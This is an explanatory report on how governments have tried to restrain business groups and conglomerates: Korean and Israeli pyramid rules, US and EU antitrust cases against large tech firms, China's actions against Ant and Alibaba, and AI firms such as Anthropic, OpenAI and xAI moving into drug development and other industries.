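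According to *공정위, 대기업 규율 '고삐'…사익편취·중복상장 기준 손질* (김, 2026), Korea's competition authority, the Fair Trade Commission, plans to raise the minimum stake that a holding-company group must keep in a newly listed subsidiary from 30% to 50%. If a holding company held the minimum stake in one such subsidiary, which in turn held the minimum stake in another, the holding company's share of the second subsidiary's profits would rise from 9% (0.3 × 0.3) to 25% (0.5 × 0.5). The commission's chairman, Ju Byung-ki, told parliament in October that the change was necessary even if it made raising money harder.

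On December 2, 2026, Korea's parliament passed a law against suppressing share prices to reduce inheritance tax. Heirs pay the tax on the market value of their shares, at rates of up to 60% for a controlling stake, so a family that expects to pass on a company has a reason to want a low share price. The law targets companies whose shares trade below 80% of net asset value, which it presumes to be suppressing their price, according to the newspaper 이데일리's *'주가 누르기 방지법' 국회 통과…PBR 0.8배 미만 상장사 표적* (2026).

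### An exception for chip plants

While Korea tightened these rules, its government was trying to loosen others so that groups could pay for chip factories. Korea has long separated finance from industry, and an industrial holding company may not own a bank or an insurer. An exception in 2020 let holding companies own venture-capital firms. Joo's *Holding Company CVC Ownership Restrictions Eased* describes the limits that came with it. The holding company had to own all of the venture firm, outsiders could supply at most 40% of a fund, and the firm could not invest in companies owned by the controlling family.

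In October 2025 President Lee met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which wanted Samsung and SK hynix to supply it with 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month. Asia Economy reported that Lee then ordered a review of the separation rules, on the condition that any change guard against monopoly abuses. Its article *AI Investment Spurs Separation Rule Relaxation Debate... Ministries Divided on the Issue* reported that ministries disagreed about how far to relax the rules.

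SK hynix had the most to gain. It expected to need about 600 trillion won ($408 billion) over several years, and the holding-company rules made it hard to raise that much from outsiders. The Korea Times' *Will new shareholding rule encourage conglomerates' investments?* (2025) sets out the chain above it. SK Inc., the holding company, owned 31.5% of SK Square, which owned 20.07% of SK hynix. SK Inc. thus controlled one of the world's leading memory-chip makers with a claim to

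0.315 × 0.2007 ≈ 6.3%

of its profits. The law required SK Square to keep at least 20%. If SK Square bought none of the new shares, SK hynix could increase its number of shares by only about 0.35% (20.07 ÷ 20 = 1.0035) before breaking the rule. It could not share ownership of a new factory company either, because a company at its level had to own 100% of any subsidiary.

In December 2025, the Korean government proposed lowering that 100% ownership requirement to 50% for advanced industries and letting such groups do some financial leasing. SK hynix and outside investors could then set up a company that builds a factory and leases it to SK hynix. The investors could supply up to half of the equity for a 20 trillion won factory without changing SK Square's stake in SK hynix.

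Solidarity for Economic Reform, a civic group, objected that SK had in effect asked for a rule tailored to its own financing plan. It said SK hynix should use profits and loans first and then issue shares. It also argued that if a public fund invested in the factory, the fund would receive only rent, while SK hynix and its chairman, Chey Tae-won, would keep the profits from the chips. This is how a lease works, but the fund would also be owed rent in years when the chips lost money. Whether the public would carry too much risk depends on how much rent SK hynix pays and who bears the loss if it no longer needs the factory.

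The proposal became a bill in July 2026 (Wang 2026, *South Korean bill could let SK Hynix bring in outside investors*). The same month, the Fair Trade Commission published a draft decree that would stop groups from using special-purpose companies and venture funds to get around existing limits, according to Asia Economy. The case for an exception is stronger than it was for many 1970s loans, because the factories have customers waiting. But the exception would add another level with outside investors to a pyramid that already had a large control wedge, and the company that needs it is important enough that the government would find it hard to refuse.

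### Israel's tycoons

Most of Israel's groups formed in the 1990s, when the country was already rich and had working courts and banks. A few families borrowed heavily to buy companies that the state was selling, or took over the businesses of older families. The groups moved into insurance, phones, supermarkets and food, and several bought newspapers or television channels. Companies in the groups grew more slowly and were less profitable than independent ones.

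At their peak in 2007 and 2008, groups controlled about three-quarters of the value of the Tel Aviv stock exchange, excluding companies also listed abroad. The largest, IDB, had seven levels of companies.

The financial crisis of 2008 hurt Israel's business groups badly. Pension funds had bought their bonds, so ordinary savers stood to lose money too. Some of the largest groups lobbied for a bailout, but the government refused. In 2010 it appointed a committee to study the groups' power. In the summer of 2011 hundreds of thousands of people protested about the cost of living, including the prices that groups charged for food and mobile phones. In its interim report later that year, the committee preferred changes in corporate governance, much as Korea had. Its final report in 2012 recommended limits on the pyramids themselves, and parliament made those limits stricter when it passed the Law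 for Promotion of Competition and Reduction of Concentration in December 2013.

The law limits a pyramid to two levels of companies with publicly traded shares or bonds. A listed parent can control a listed subsidiary, but the subsidiary cannot control another listed company. Existing groups had until December 2017 to get down to three levels and until December 2019 to reach two.

The law also separates large financial firms from large non-financial ones. According to Botosh (2020), *A Description and Analysis of the Implementation of the Concentration Law*, a review for Israel's parliament, a non-financial group counts as large if its annual sales or debts exceed 6 billion shekels (about $1.7 billion in 2020), and a financial firm if its assets exceed 40 billion shekels. Anyone who owns 5% of a large non-financial group may not control a large financial firm or hold more than 10% of it.

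Eight groups had both financial and non-financial firms. Three sold the financial firms and three sold the non-financial ones. The Ofer family divided its group so that one member kept the property company and another kept the stake in a bank. The Arison group sold its construction company and then gave up control of Bank Hapoalim, which had 29% of the banking system's assets.

### Reviewing the whole group before granting a licence

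The third part of the law applies when the state grants a licence or sells a company in an essential industry, such as electricity, water, ports, buses or broadcasting. In an ordinary competition review of a new power station, regulators consider how much electricity the applicant already sells, but Israel's regulators must also consider what else the applicant controls.

A committee of three senior officials, chaired by the head of Israel's Competition Authority, keeps a list of "concentrated" groups. It includes all the large financial and non-financial groups, owners of influential media, and any group that handles at least half of the activity in an essential market where it has a licence. A group can also qualify by holding ten or more licences or contracts across at least four essential sectors. In September 2019 the list had 75 groups, including 30 listed for their media influence.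 When a listed group applies for a licence, the regulator must consult the committee, which publishes its opinion. The committee issued 27 opinions between 2015 and 2019.

The committee looks at how much harm a group could do by interrupting a service, and at the group's sales, debts and exports. It also considers how often the group meets its regulators, how heavily it lobbies and whether officials depend on it for information. But the committee published this method only in March 2019, more than four years after the reviews began, and gave no exact weights for these factors. A group could therefore find it hard to predict the result of its review.

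In the clearest case, a company owned by the businessman Idan Ofer wanted a licence to generate electricity in 2017. His group already held about 20 licences and other rights in nine essential sectors, including oil refining and the right to extract minerals from the Dead Sea. Sales at two of its companies equalled 3.3% of national output, and it had a stake in a television channel and its news company. The committee called the group the most concentrated in Israel and opposed the licence. In 2019 it agreed to new licences on the condition that Ofer sell his media holdings, and his group promised to stay out of Israeli media for 25 years. The committee accepted a larger role for the group in electricity because it thought the group's influence over politicians was the greater danger.

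In Jerusalem the committee recommended barring the Arison group's construction company, Shikun & Binui, from bidding to build and run light-rail lines. It was concerned that the same owner controlled the country's largest bank, which lent to many infrastructure projects. The group sold Shikun & Binui on June 13, 2018, so the objection no longer applied. Botosh suggests that the committee's opinion may have influenced the sale, but gives two dates for the opinion, June 5, 2017 and June 5, 2018. If the 2018 date is right, the sale came eight days later, and the parties had almost certainly been negotiating it before the opinion appeared.

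The committee was less consistent about the post office. In 2015 it recommended excluding the most concentrated groups from the sale. In 2018 it advised the government to let anyone enter the first round and examine the effects afterwards.

### What changed in Israel

Hamdani and colleagues find that Israel had 34 business groups in 2008 and 13 at the end of 2019. Like the American study, they count only groups with at least three listed companies. The groups' share of the stock market's value fell from over 70% in 2010 to about 30%, and no remaining group had more than two levels.

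These figures overstate how much control the families lost. The law directly affected 37 listed companies, 28 through the limit on levels and nine through the separation of finance and industry. In 21 cases the owner removed a level by taking the company off the exchange or merging it with another company in the group. The outside shareholders sold their shares and could no longer be exploited, but the family still controlled the business. Suppose groups control 70 billion shekels of a stock market worth 100 billion, and they buy out companies worth 20 billion. Their share of the market falls from 70% to 62.5% (50 ÷ 80), although they still control all the same companies.

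Owners could also dispute what counts as control. One company in the former IDB group reduced its stake in the property firm Gav-Yam to 34.9% and said it no longer controlled the firm. Two campaigning organisations replied that the company was still by far the largest shareholder and that the man at the top of the group controlled Gav-Yam's board. The Justice Ministry was still examining the matter in January 2020.

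Tighter credit accounted for much of the remaining decline of Israel's business groups. In 2011, Israel's central bank lowered the limit on a bank's lending to one group of related borrowers from 30% of the bank's capital to 25%, and in 2015 it adopted a narrower definition of capital. The share of bank credit that went to the 20 largest groups of borrowers fell from 54.6% in 2008 to 30.4% in 2017. Owners who could no longer renew their loans had to sell companies or surrender them to creditors. IDB changed hands as its finances failed, and in September 2020 a court ordered the liquidation of one of its main holding companies.

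Companies' own explanations also suggest that the law was not the main cause. Botosh cites a study by Israel's securities regulator of 68 companies that removed a level between 2010 and 2018. Companies gave financial difficulties as the reason in 31 cases, business strategy in 20 and the law in only 11. The law may have mattered more than these figures suggest, because a company that expected a ban on its structure might well have called an early sale "strategy". The law also stops anyone from rebuilding a tall pyramid when credit becomes easy again.

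Credit to small businesses rose by 55% between 2011 and 2018, while credit to large ones fell by 7.6%. This is the best sign that conditions improved for companies outside the groups, though Israel's bank reforms in the same period may have contributed. There is much less evidence about prices, which had set off the protests. Hamdani and colleagues note that the remaining groups operate in fewer of the same markets and so have less reason to avoid competing, but they do not measure what customers paid. Both evaluations date from 2020, within a year of the final deadline, so they cannot show whether owners have since found new ways to extend their control.

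### Four countries compared

Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh (2020), in *Using regulation to dismantle pyramidal business groups*, examine Korea and Israel alongside the American and Japanese breakups of the 1930s and 1940s. For each country they describe the measures and the politics behind them, then compare the groups before and after. They do not estimate what would have happened without the measures. They ask what works once a government has decided to restrain groups, not whether it should.

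They conclude that governments succeed when they use several tools designed for business groups and keep using them for years. In their view, antitrust law is not enough, and neither is governance reform, because a group that treats its shareholders well can still have too much influence over politicians. Governments also need lasting political support and, as Japan's experience suggests, limits on banks' power.

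The evidence that reform depends on persistence is stronger than the evidence that it depends on particular measures. Of the four countries, only Korea relied mainly on governance reforms, but over the years it also tried many of the structural measures that worked elsewhere. It banned holding companies, taxed dividends between companies and restricted the groups' control of banks, then added exemptions or changed course when governments changed. In ProMarket, Hamdani and colleagues suggest that lobbying by the groups may explain why support for reform did not last. Korea lacked consistent policy and, after 1997, also lacked a serious attempt to limit the size of its groups. Four countries are too few to show which mattered more. Korea's largest groups were also unusually successful exporters, which would have made them hard to shrink by any method.

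Israel is better evidence for structural limits because its committee considered governance reform before choosing to limit pyramids, and it had no foreign occupation or depression to help it. However, the credit squeeze came at the same time as the reform.

Hamdani and colleagues acknowledge that they can draw only "tentative conjectures" from four countries that were not selected at random. They chose countries whose governments had set out to restrain business groups. That leaves out South Africa, where large groups broke up without any law against pyramids, and any country that passed such a law and saw little change.

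## Attempts to limit digital companies that span many markets, 2017 to 2026

Israel's limit on tiers of listed companies would hardly affect Amazon or Alphabet, Google's parent, because each wholly owns most of its businesses. Some founders of digital companies do hold a much larger share of the votes than of the equity, but through shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, the owner of Facebook, with about 13% of its shares. Governments therefore needed other tools to limit these companies. American agencies asked courts for breakups and have not won one. China's leaders forced their largest internet companies out of some businesses and then relented, while the EU mostly regulated how such companies behave.

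### Are they conglomerates?

In The Business Standard's *Tech Companies Are Big. They Are Not Conglomerates*, the historian Stephen Mihm argues that Apple, Google and Amazon buy businesses that are meant to work together. In the 1960s, executives at the conglomerate LTV could not reliably remember everything the company owned.

Large digital companies differ in how closely their businesses are connected. Google's search engine, Chrome browser and advertising tools share data, software and customers, but Alphabet's driverless-car company, Waymo, is much less connected to them. Amazon's cloud business earns more than half of the company's operating profit and could probably manage without the online shop. Tencent runs the messaging app WeChat and a large games business itself, and has also bought minority stakes in hundreds of other companies, some of which get customers through WeChat.

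Loosely connected businesses are easy to separate. In December 2021 Tencent gave its shareholders most of its stake in the online retailer JD.com, worth about $16 billion, and both companies carried on as before. Selling Waymo would be almost as simple, but it would not weaken Google's position in search. Separating businesses that share data and software is harder, because someone has to copy the shared asset or give it to one side and make the other pay for access. Customers may also lose services that worked well together. But this sharing often lets a company use its strength in one market to win another, so separation may achieve the most for the businesses that are hardest to separate.

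### Khan's case for separation

Lina Khan, then a law student at Yale, argued in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017) that Amazon's power went undetected under antitrust law because the law had become too focused on consumer prices. Amazon competed with sellers who depended on its marketplace. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), she proposed structural separation, which would let a company run a dominant platform or sell on it, but not both.

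If Amazon earns a $15 commission on an independent seller's $100 coffee machine and a $25 profit on its own machine at the same price, it gains $10 each time it steers a customer to its own, even if the other one is better. Amazon can also see which products sell well and copy them. To enforce a rule against Amazon favouring its own products, regulators must examine search rankings that it can change at any time, whereas separating the marketplace from Amazon's own product business would remove the motive.

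Khan pointed out that the United States had often done this. A 1906 law stopped railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could refuse wagons to rival mines. Later laws kept bank holding companies out of most other kinds of business.

An obvious objection to separation is that customers may like what it would end. Amazon's own brands can force other sellers to lower their prices, and a map inside a search page is convenient. The boundary between a platform and the products built on it is also hard to define. Phone operating systems once came without a torch or camera app, and a strict rule might have kept them that way. Khan's argument is stronger for marketplaces than for software, because running a marketplace is easy to distinguish from selling on it.

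In October 2020 the Democratic staff of a House antitrust subcommittee, which Khan had advised, published a report of about 450 pages on Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. It recommended structural separation and limits on which lines of business a dominant platform could enter. Ken Buck, a Republican on the subcommittee, agreed with many of its findings but rejected separation.

The Ending Platform Monopolies Act followed in 2021. It would have applied to platforms with at least 50 million monthly American users and owners worth at least $600 billion. Those owners could not have kept another business that sold through the platform or created a conflict of interest with it. The bill did not limit how many industries a company could enter, so Amazon could still have expanded into one unrelated to its marketplace. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 21 votes to 20, with some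 California Democrats voting against it, but it went no further. A milder bill, which would only have banned platforms from favouring their own products, cleared a Senate committee by 16 votes to 6 in 2022 but never reached a full Senate vote.

Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to early 2025, but without a new law the government had to rely on the Sherman Act and similar statutes. These let courts order a breakup only to remedy a violation. The 1935 law on utility groups had required divestitures even when a group had done nothing illegal.

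### Google keeps Chrome

In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search. Google handled nearly 90% of American queries, and in 2021 it paid Apple, Samsung and others $26.3 billion to make it the default search engine on their devices and browsers. The Justice Department asked Mehta to order Google to sell Chrome, and to sell the Android operating system too if competition had not improved after five years.

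In September 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or Android. He accepted that the payments had contributed significantly to Google's monopoly, which justified more than an order to stop. But he held that a more drastic remedy needs stronger proof that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly. He wrote that the government had "overreached" because Google had not used Chrome or Android to impose the illegal restrictions (opinion reproduced in part in Picker 2025, in *Antitrust*). He also thought the forced sales would be "incredibly messy and highly risky" (Reason Foundation, *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition*).

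The judge ordered Google to share with qualified rivals some of what it had gained from its monopoly. They get a one-time copy of part of Google's web index, along with data on what users search for and click on. For five years they can also show Google's results as their own while they build a better search engine. A rival can do this for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and the limit falls after that.

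"GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote, in a passage that MLex quotes. Generative AI made him more lenient about Google's payments for default positions. He thought AI companies had the money to compete for those positions, which older search engines had lacked, so he let Google keep paying as long as the deals were not exclusive and partners could change the default every year. But generative AI also led him to extend the order to AI companies and products. AI companies that plan to compete in search can get Google's data, and Google may not make exclusive deals for its AI app, Gemini.

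Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, thinks Mehta was right to refuse a breakup. The decision to allow payments is harder to defend. Mehta recognised that phone makers would tend to stay with Google because it could pay more, and said he might reconsider if competition did not recover.

Google appealed in January 2026, and the government cross-appealed in February. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on October 21, the Department of Justice asks only for a ban on the payments and does not contest the ruling on Chrome. It warns that AI companies may lose their chance to challenge Google while Google spends its monopoly profits on keeping them out. Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) complains instead that the order goes too far, reaching AI markets that the trial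 never examined. The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the government filed its brief.

### Meta's monopoly expires before the trial

The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to show that Meta held a monopoly at the time of the trial, and that the agency had failed to do so. The court therefore never had to decide whether to break up Meta.

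The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left out TikTok and YouTube. Boasberg accepted that this might have been a real market when the FTC sued, but by 2025 people on Facebook and Instagram mostly watched short videos from strangers, as they did on TikTok. Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* quotes his explanation that videos "recommended by AI" had displaced friends' posts. This AI mattered because it chose what people watched, whether or not it generated any of it. According to Steptoe's *Musings on Meta*, including TikTok alone in the market was enough to defeat the FTC's case.

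Boasberg relied on the wording of the law, which lets the FTC seek an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" antitrust law. According to *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (Koenig, 2026), the FTC argues on appeal that he should have judged Meta's position at the time the agency sued. Boasberg's reading makes some practical sense, because breaking up a company that has lost its monopoly may achieve little. But it also rewards delay, because a company could buy its most dangerous rivals, profit for years and escape if the market changes before the trial. More than two dozen state attorneys general support the FTC, and outside groups were still filing briefs in late August 2026.

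### Google keeps its advertising exchange

The government had its best chance of a breakup in advertising technology, because Google's illegal conduct involved the same products that the government wanted to separate. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied its exchange, AdX, where websites auction advertising space, to DFP, the software that websites use to manage that space. The government asked her to make Google sell AdX and publish the DFP code that picks the winner of each auction. Google might later have had to sell the rest of DFP.

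Brinkema rejected all of this on September 2, 2026. In the opinion, unsealed two weeks later, she called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Google had argued that the products were too tightly integrated to separate, and she agreed that separation would be very complex. She also objected that the government had not found a committed buyer. According to Digiday, she had noted during the trial that an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review, and that appeals could delay a sale for years, while conduct rules could take effect within a year.

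AI was another reason. Brinkema acknowledged that it had changed advertising technology less than search, but thought that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long breakup. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, objects that the government had shown that Google found a new way to favour itself whenever it gave up an old one. She also thinks AI has strengthened Google's position in search since Mehta's ruling.

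For six years, Google must instead share auction data, stop steering advertisers' bids to its own exchange, and let rival exchanges and publishers' software connect to its products on equal terms. Before the ruling, the Department of Justice had warned that such rules would turn the court and the government into "ad tech bureaucrats". Afterwards, the department (2026) praised the order and said it was still considering its options.

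Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* points out that the agencies have now failed in all three attempts to break up large technology companies, with trials of Amazon and Apple still ahead. In both Google cases, the judge relied partly on a forecast that AI would bring new competition. The forecast may prove correct, but Google is also a leading AI company, so some of the disruption could come from Google.

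### China and the "disorderly expansion of capital"

By 2020 China's Ant Group, an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, ran the payment app Alipay and sold loans, insurance and investment funds through it. Its listing in Shanghai and Hong Kong was due to raise about $34 billion, more than any previous listing. On October 24 that year Jack Ma, who had founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, publicly accused regulators of stifling innovation and banks of thinking like pawnshops. On November 3, two days before trading was due to start, regulators halted the listing, which they could do without persuading a court.

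They had a financial reason as well as a political one. Ant arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, and banks carried most of the rest. Draft rules published the day before the halt required online lenders to fund at least 30% of each loan they made jointly with a bank. Previously, 2 yuan of Ant's own money could support 100 yuan of loans. Under the new rule it would support

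2 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 6.7 yuan.

Regulators in many countries might have worried about Ant, but few would have waited until the week of the listing to act.

In December 2020 the Chinese Communist Party's leaders promised to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital". Some of what followed was ordinary antitrust enforcement. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its domestic sales in 2019, for forbidding merchants to sell on rival sites.

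Other measures directly targeted entry into new industries. When internet companies began selling subsidised vegetables through neighbourhood groups, the *People's Daily* told them to think less about cabbages and more about science, and regulators restricted their discounts. New rules required a company that controlled several kinds of financial firm to put them under a licensed holding company. In July 2021 the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and barred listed companies from investing in it. It also moved to keep private capital out of the news business.

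These measures led Ma to give up control of Ant in January 2023. He had held more than half of the votes with roughly a tenth of the shares. Alibaba's own restructuring achieved less. In March 2023 it announced a division into six businesses, most of which could seek separate listings. By the following March it had cancelled the spin-off of its cloud business, blaming American limits on chip exports, and withdrawn the planned listing of its logistics company. It later recombined several of its shopping businesses.

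The government had begun to relax by then. In April 2022, with the economy weak, the leadership promised to support internet platforms. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant about 7 billion yuan and said that most of the problems at the large platforms' financial businesses had been corrected. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with leading entrepreneurs. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, in *High Wire* (2024), argues that such swings happen because China's top leaders learn of problems late, and agencies then compete to show their loyalty by enforcing harshly until the damage becomes obvious.

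Investors lost heavily, with Alibaba's shares falling by about four-fifths between October 2020 and October 2022. The effect on new companies is much less certain. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024, using figures from the data provider IT Juzi, that the number of start-ups founded each year had fallen from 51,302 in 2018 to 1,202 in 2023. These figures overstate the fall, because such databases often add young companies only years later, when they raise money. The period also begins two years before the campaign and includes the pandemic, a property slump and tighter American rules on investment in China. The campaign probably discouraged investors, who had watched the government abolish most of the tutoring industry in a weekend, but these figures can't show by how much. They also don't support the hope that restraining the largest companies would quickly make room for new ones.

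### Booking and the ecosystem theory

In Europe, the most direct challenge to digital companies expanding across markets came through merger law. Booking, which had almost 70% of the European market for hotel reservations through online travel agencies, agreed in 2021 to buy the flight-booking company eTraveli for €1.63 billion. The European Commission blocked the purchase in 2023, even though the two companies hardly competed. Travellers usually book a flight first, so the purchase would have let Booking offer hotels to eTraveli's flight customers. The Commission argued that this would create a travel "ecosystem" that other hotel sites could not match. Britain's competition authority had considered similar concerns and approved the deal.

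In September 2026 the EU's General Court (2026) upheld the ban on Booking's purchase, although it found errors in the Commission's figures. The purchase might have raised Booking's share of hotel reservations by only a few tenths of a percentage point. The Commission had also not shown that hotels would leave rival sites or pay Booking higher commissions. The court still accepted that the deal would make Booking, which was already dominant, harder to challenge. A site with more travellers attracts more hotels, and those hotels attract more travellers, so even a small gain could reinforce Booking's lead. Selling flights was also one of the few ways to reach hotel customers that Booking did not yet dominate.

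The theory resembles the entrenchment argument that American courts used against Procter & Gamble in the 1960s, and it has the same weakness, which is that it can block a merger that benefits customers. Booking said it was offering the convenience of a one-stop shop, and the court did not deny this. It held that companies cannot defend a merger as fair competition, because merger law concerns the structure of the market. The law firm Weil concludes that the EU can now block even very small acquisitions by dominant companies. The Commission's draft merger guidelines would make entrenchment a standard reason for blocking acquisitions. The theory applies only to acquisitions, so it would not have stopped Booking from building its own flight business.

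### What the Digital Markets Act leaves open

The EU's Digital Markets Act, whose main duties took effect in March 2024, applies to "gatekeepers", companies that run services such as search engines, app stores and marketplaces with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not stop them from entering new markets. The Commission first named Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers, and added Booking in 2024.

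The Act limits the advantages that a gatekeeper can take into a new market. If Amazon decided to sell its own brand of bicycles, it would not need permission, but it could not use the private sales data of bicycle shops on its marketplace to decide what to make, or unfairly rank its own bicycles above theirs. It would also need customers' consent before combining their personal data from different services. These rules restrict how Amazon can act on the conflict of interest that Khan described but do not remove it, so they depend on constant supervision.

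Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about any purchase of another digital company, however small. But the Act lets the Commission temporarily ban a gatekeeper's acquisitions, or as a last resort order it to sell a business, only after the gatekeeper has committed at least three breaches in eight years.

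## AI firms enter other industries, 2023 to 2026

Neither the Digital Markets Act nor American antitrust law stops an AI firm from starting a drug company. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began developing drugs, less than a year after it started selling specialised software to drugmakers. A frontier AI firm usually starts by selling access to its model. It can then sell a finished product to the same customers, do part of their work for them, or buy or found companies in their industry, and with each step it competes more with those customers. An owner can also combine an AI firm with businesses he already controls.

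### From selling a model to developing drugs

A business that buys access sends its text or data to the model over the internet and pays according to how much the model reads and writes. The AI firm needs to know almost nothing about the customer's industry. By September 30, 2026, nine of the world's ten largest drugmakers were Anthropic customers, according to the company's prospectus, as cited in *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* (刘, 2026). Each had paid at least $100,000 over the previous year. That minimum is very little for companies that spend an average of $2.67 billion to develop a drug, so it doesn't show that they depend on Claude.

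A finished product takes more knowledge of the customer's work. Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Services in July 2025 and Claude for Life Sciences that October. The life-sciences product connects to databases and laboratory software that biologists already use. The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* reports that the head of Anthropic's life-sciences group said he hoped scientists worldwide would use Claude for a sizeable share of their work, as programmers already did. In June 2026 the company added Claude Science, a workbench for researchers, which the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk plans to use (Jensen 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development*).

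In finance, OpenAI and Anthropic compete for banks' budgets with start-ups such as Rogo and Hebbia, which automate analysts' work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) points out that owners of financial data, such as the London Stock Exchange Group, sell it to both sides, so they earn money whoever wins.

An AI firm can also do the work itself and charge for the result. Alphabet's Waymo carries passengers instead of only selling driving software to taxi companies. Anthropic has partly done the same in medicine. *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships in which Anthropic's scientists worked with six organisations that develop drugs. One of them, Enveda, used Claude to check 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* reports that Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers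 had found and flagged seven more, and that the time people spent on the review fell from over 25 hours to under three. Results like these are weak evidence of whether more drugs will succeed in trials.

Anthropic moved into drug development itself mainly by buying very small companies. In April 2026 it bought Coefficient Bio, a start-up with fewer than ten people, reportedly for $400 million in shares. In July it announced plans for its own research on neglected diseases, according to WTOP News' *AI giant Anthropic creates drug research tool* (2026). By September it had a biology laboratory, Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported.

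Anthropic also bought Mithril Medicine in July, but it did not disclose the purchase until October and did not give the price. Mithril had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger, who was developing treatments for two rare muscle diseases. The treatments are now among Anthropic's first drug programmes. 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) reports that four of eight untreated mice died during one experiment, compared with one mouse on the highest dose. Anthropic expects to be ready for human trials no earlier than the end of 2028, so it is many years from selling a drug.

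Its rivals have taken similar steps. In October 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy Orchestra Bio, whose AI agents track drug programmes. When a manufacturing batch fails, for example, the agents identify which trial dates will slip, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026). Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, designs drugs with Eli Lilly and Novartis. Ellis-Taitt's *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (2026) reports that one biotech investor expects a frontier AI firm to buy a whole pharmaceutical company in 2027.

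These firms have chosen different legal forms. Anthropic keeps its drug programmes inside the company, as a conglomerate would. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, instead spun off its drug business as Anew Labs, which has reportedly raised about $290 million at a valuation of about $1.5 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors received

0.29 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 19%

of the company. A parent that keeps control of such a company has the first link of a pyramid. It could repeat the arrangement in one industry after another, with outsiders paying much of the cost each time.

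### Musk, Bezos and the holding company

Elon Musk has brought the most businesses under one owner. His AI firm xAI took over the social network X in 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026. Posts on X are an asset to both X and xAI, which trains its models on them. The link between chatbots and rockets is less direct. Musk's main argument for the SpaceX takeover was that data centres could one day run in orbit.

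In *AI revives the conglomerate*, Hoffman (2026) expected SpaceX to buy the carmaker Tesla after SpaceX's stock-market listing in June. Tesla was worth about $1.4 trillion, too much for anyone to pay in cash, but a listed SpaceX could pay in shares, as the conglomerates of the 1960s usually did. Because SpaceX is a conglomerate and not a pyramid, Musk can't gain by moving profits from its rockets to its chatbots. Mergers are riskier for outside shareholders, because a person who controls both companies can set terms that favor one company's shareholders over the other's. That was the complaint about Samsung's merger in 2015.

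Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has started Prometheus, a laboratory for "physical AI". Hoffman understands that it has a more ambitious second stage, in which it would own companies, as Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway does, and use AI to help run them. Bezos would not discuss this with her, so it is still one journalist's account of a plan.

### Customers who may be training a competitor

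Anthropic and OpenAI want more data from companies in finance, biotechnology and energy so that their models can outperform people in those fields. Many of these companies don't trust the AI firms with their data, according to The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data*.

Suppose a drugmaker has spent $200 million learning that a certain kind of molecule damages the liver. It never publishes the failure, because doing so would save its rivals the same expense. If the drugmaker uses an AI model to analyse the results, and the model's owner also develops drugs, the owner has a reason to want that knowledge. AI firms generally promise not to train their models on business customers' data, but customers can't easily check. Amazon has the same conflict of interest when it sees which of its sellers' products do well.

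An employee of XtalPi, a Chinese company that uses AI to design drugs, told 刘 that the large AI firms lack the experimental data that companies keep private and the laboratories to test the molecules their models propose. XtalPi competes with these firms and would like them to need partners, but the comment may explain why Anthropic wanted a laboratory years before it could sell a drug. Its own experiments produce the kind of data that customers may refuse to share, and it can use that data to test and improve Claude. Customers who withhold their data may therefore give AI firms a reason to enter their industry.

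### Who owns shares in whom

Chip and cloud companies own parts of the AI firms that buy from them. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) listed the main investments at the time. Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in OpenAI, and Alphabet and Amazon in Anthropic. In China, Alibaba and Tencent had invested in Moonshot. The connections have since multiplied. In February 2026 Amazon and Nvidia joined a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI, so Amazon has now invested in two rival AI firms while developing its own models.

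Much of this money returns to the investor. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for a stake in an AI firm, which then spends $8 billion of it on the cloud company's computers. The cloud company gets the stake and $8 billion in extra sales, at a net cost of $2 billion plus the expense of running the computers. But if the AI firm fails, the cloud company loses its investment and a large customer at once.

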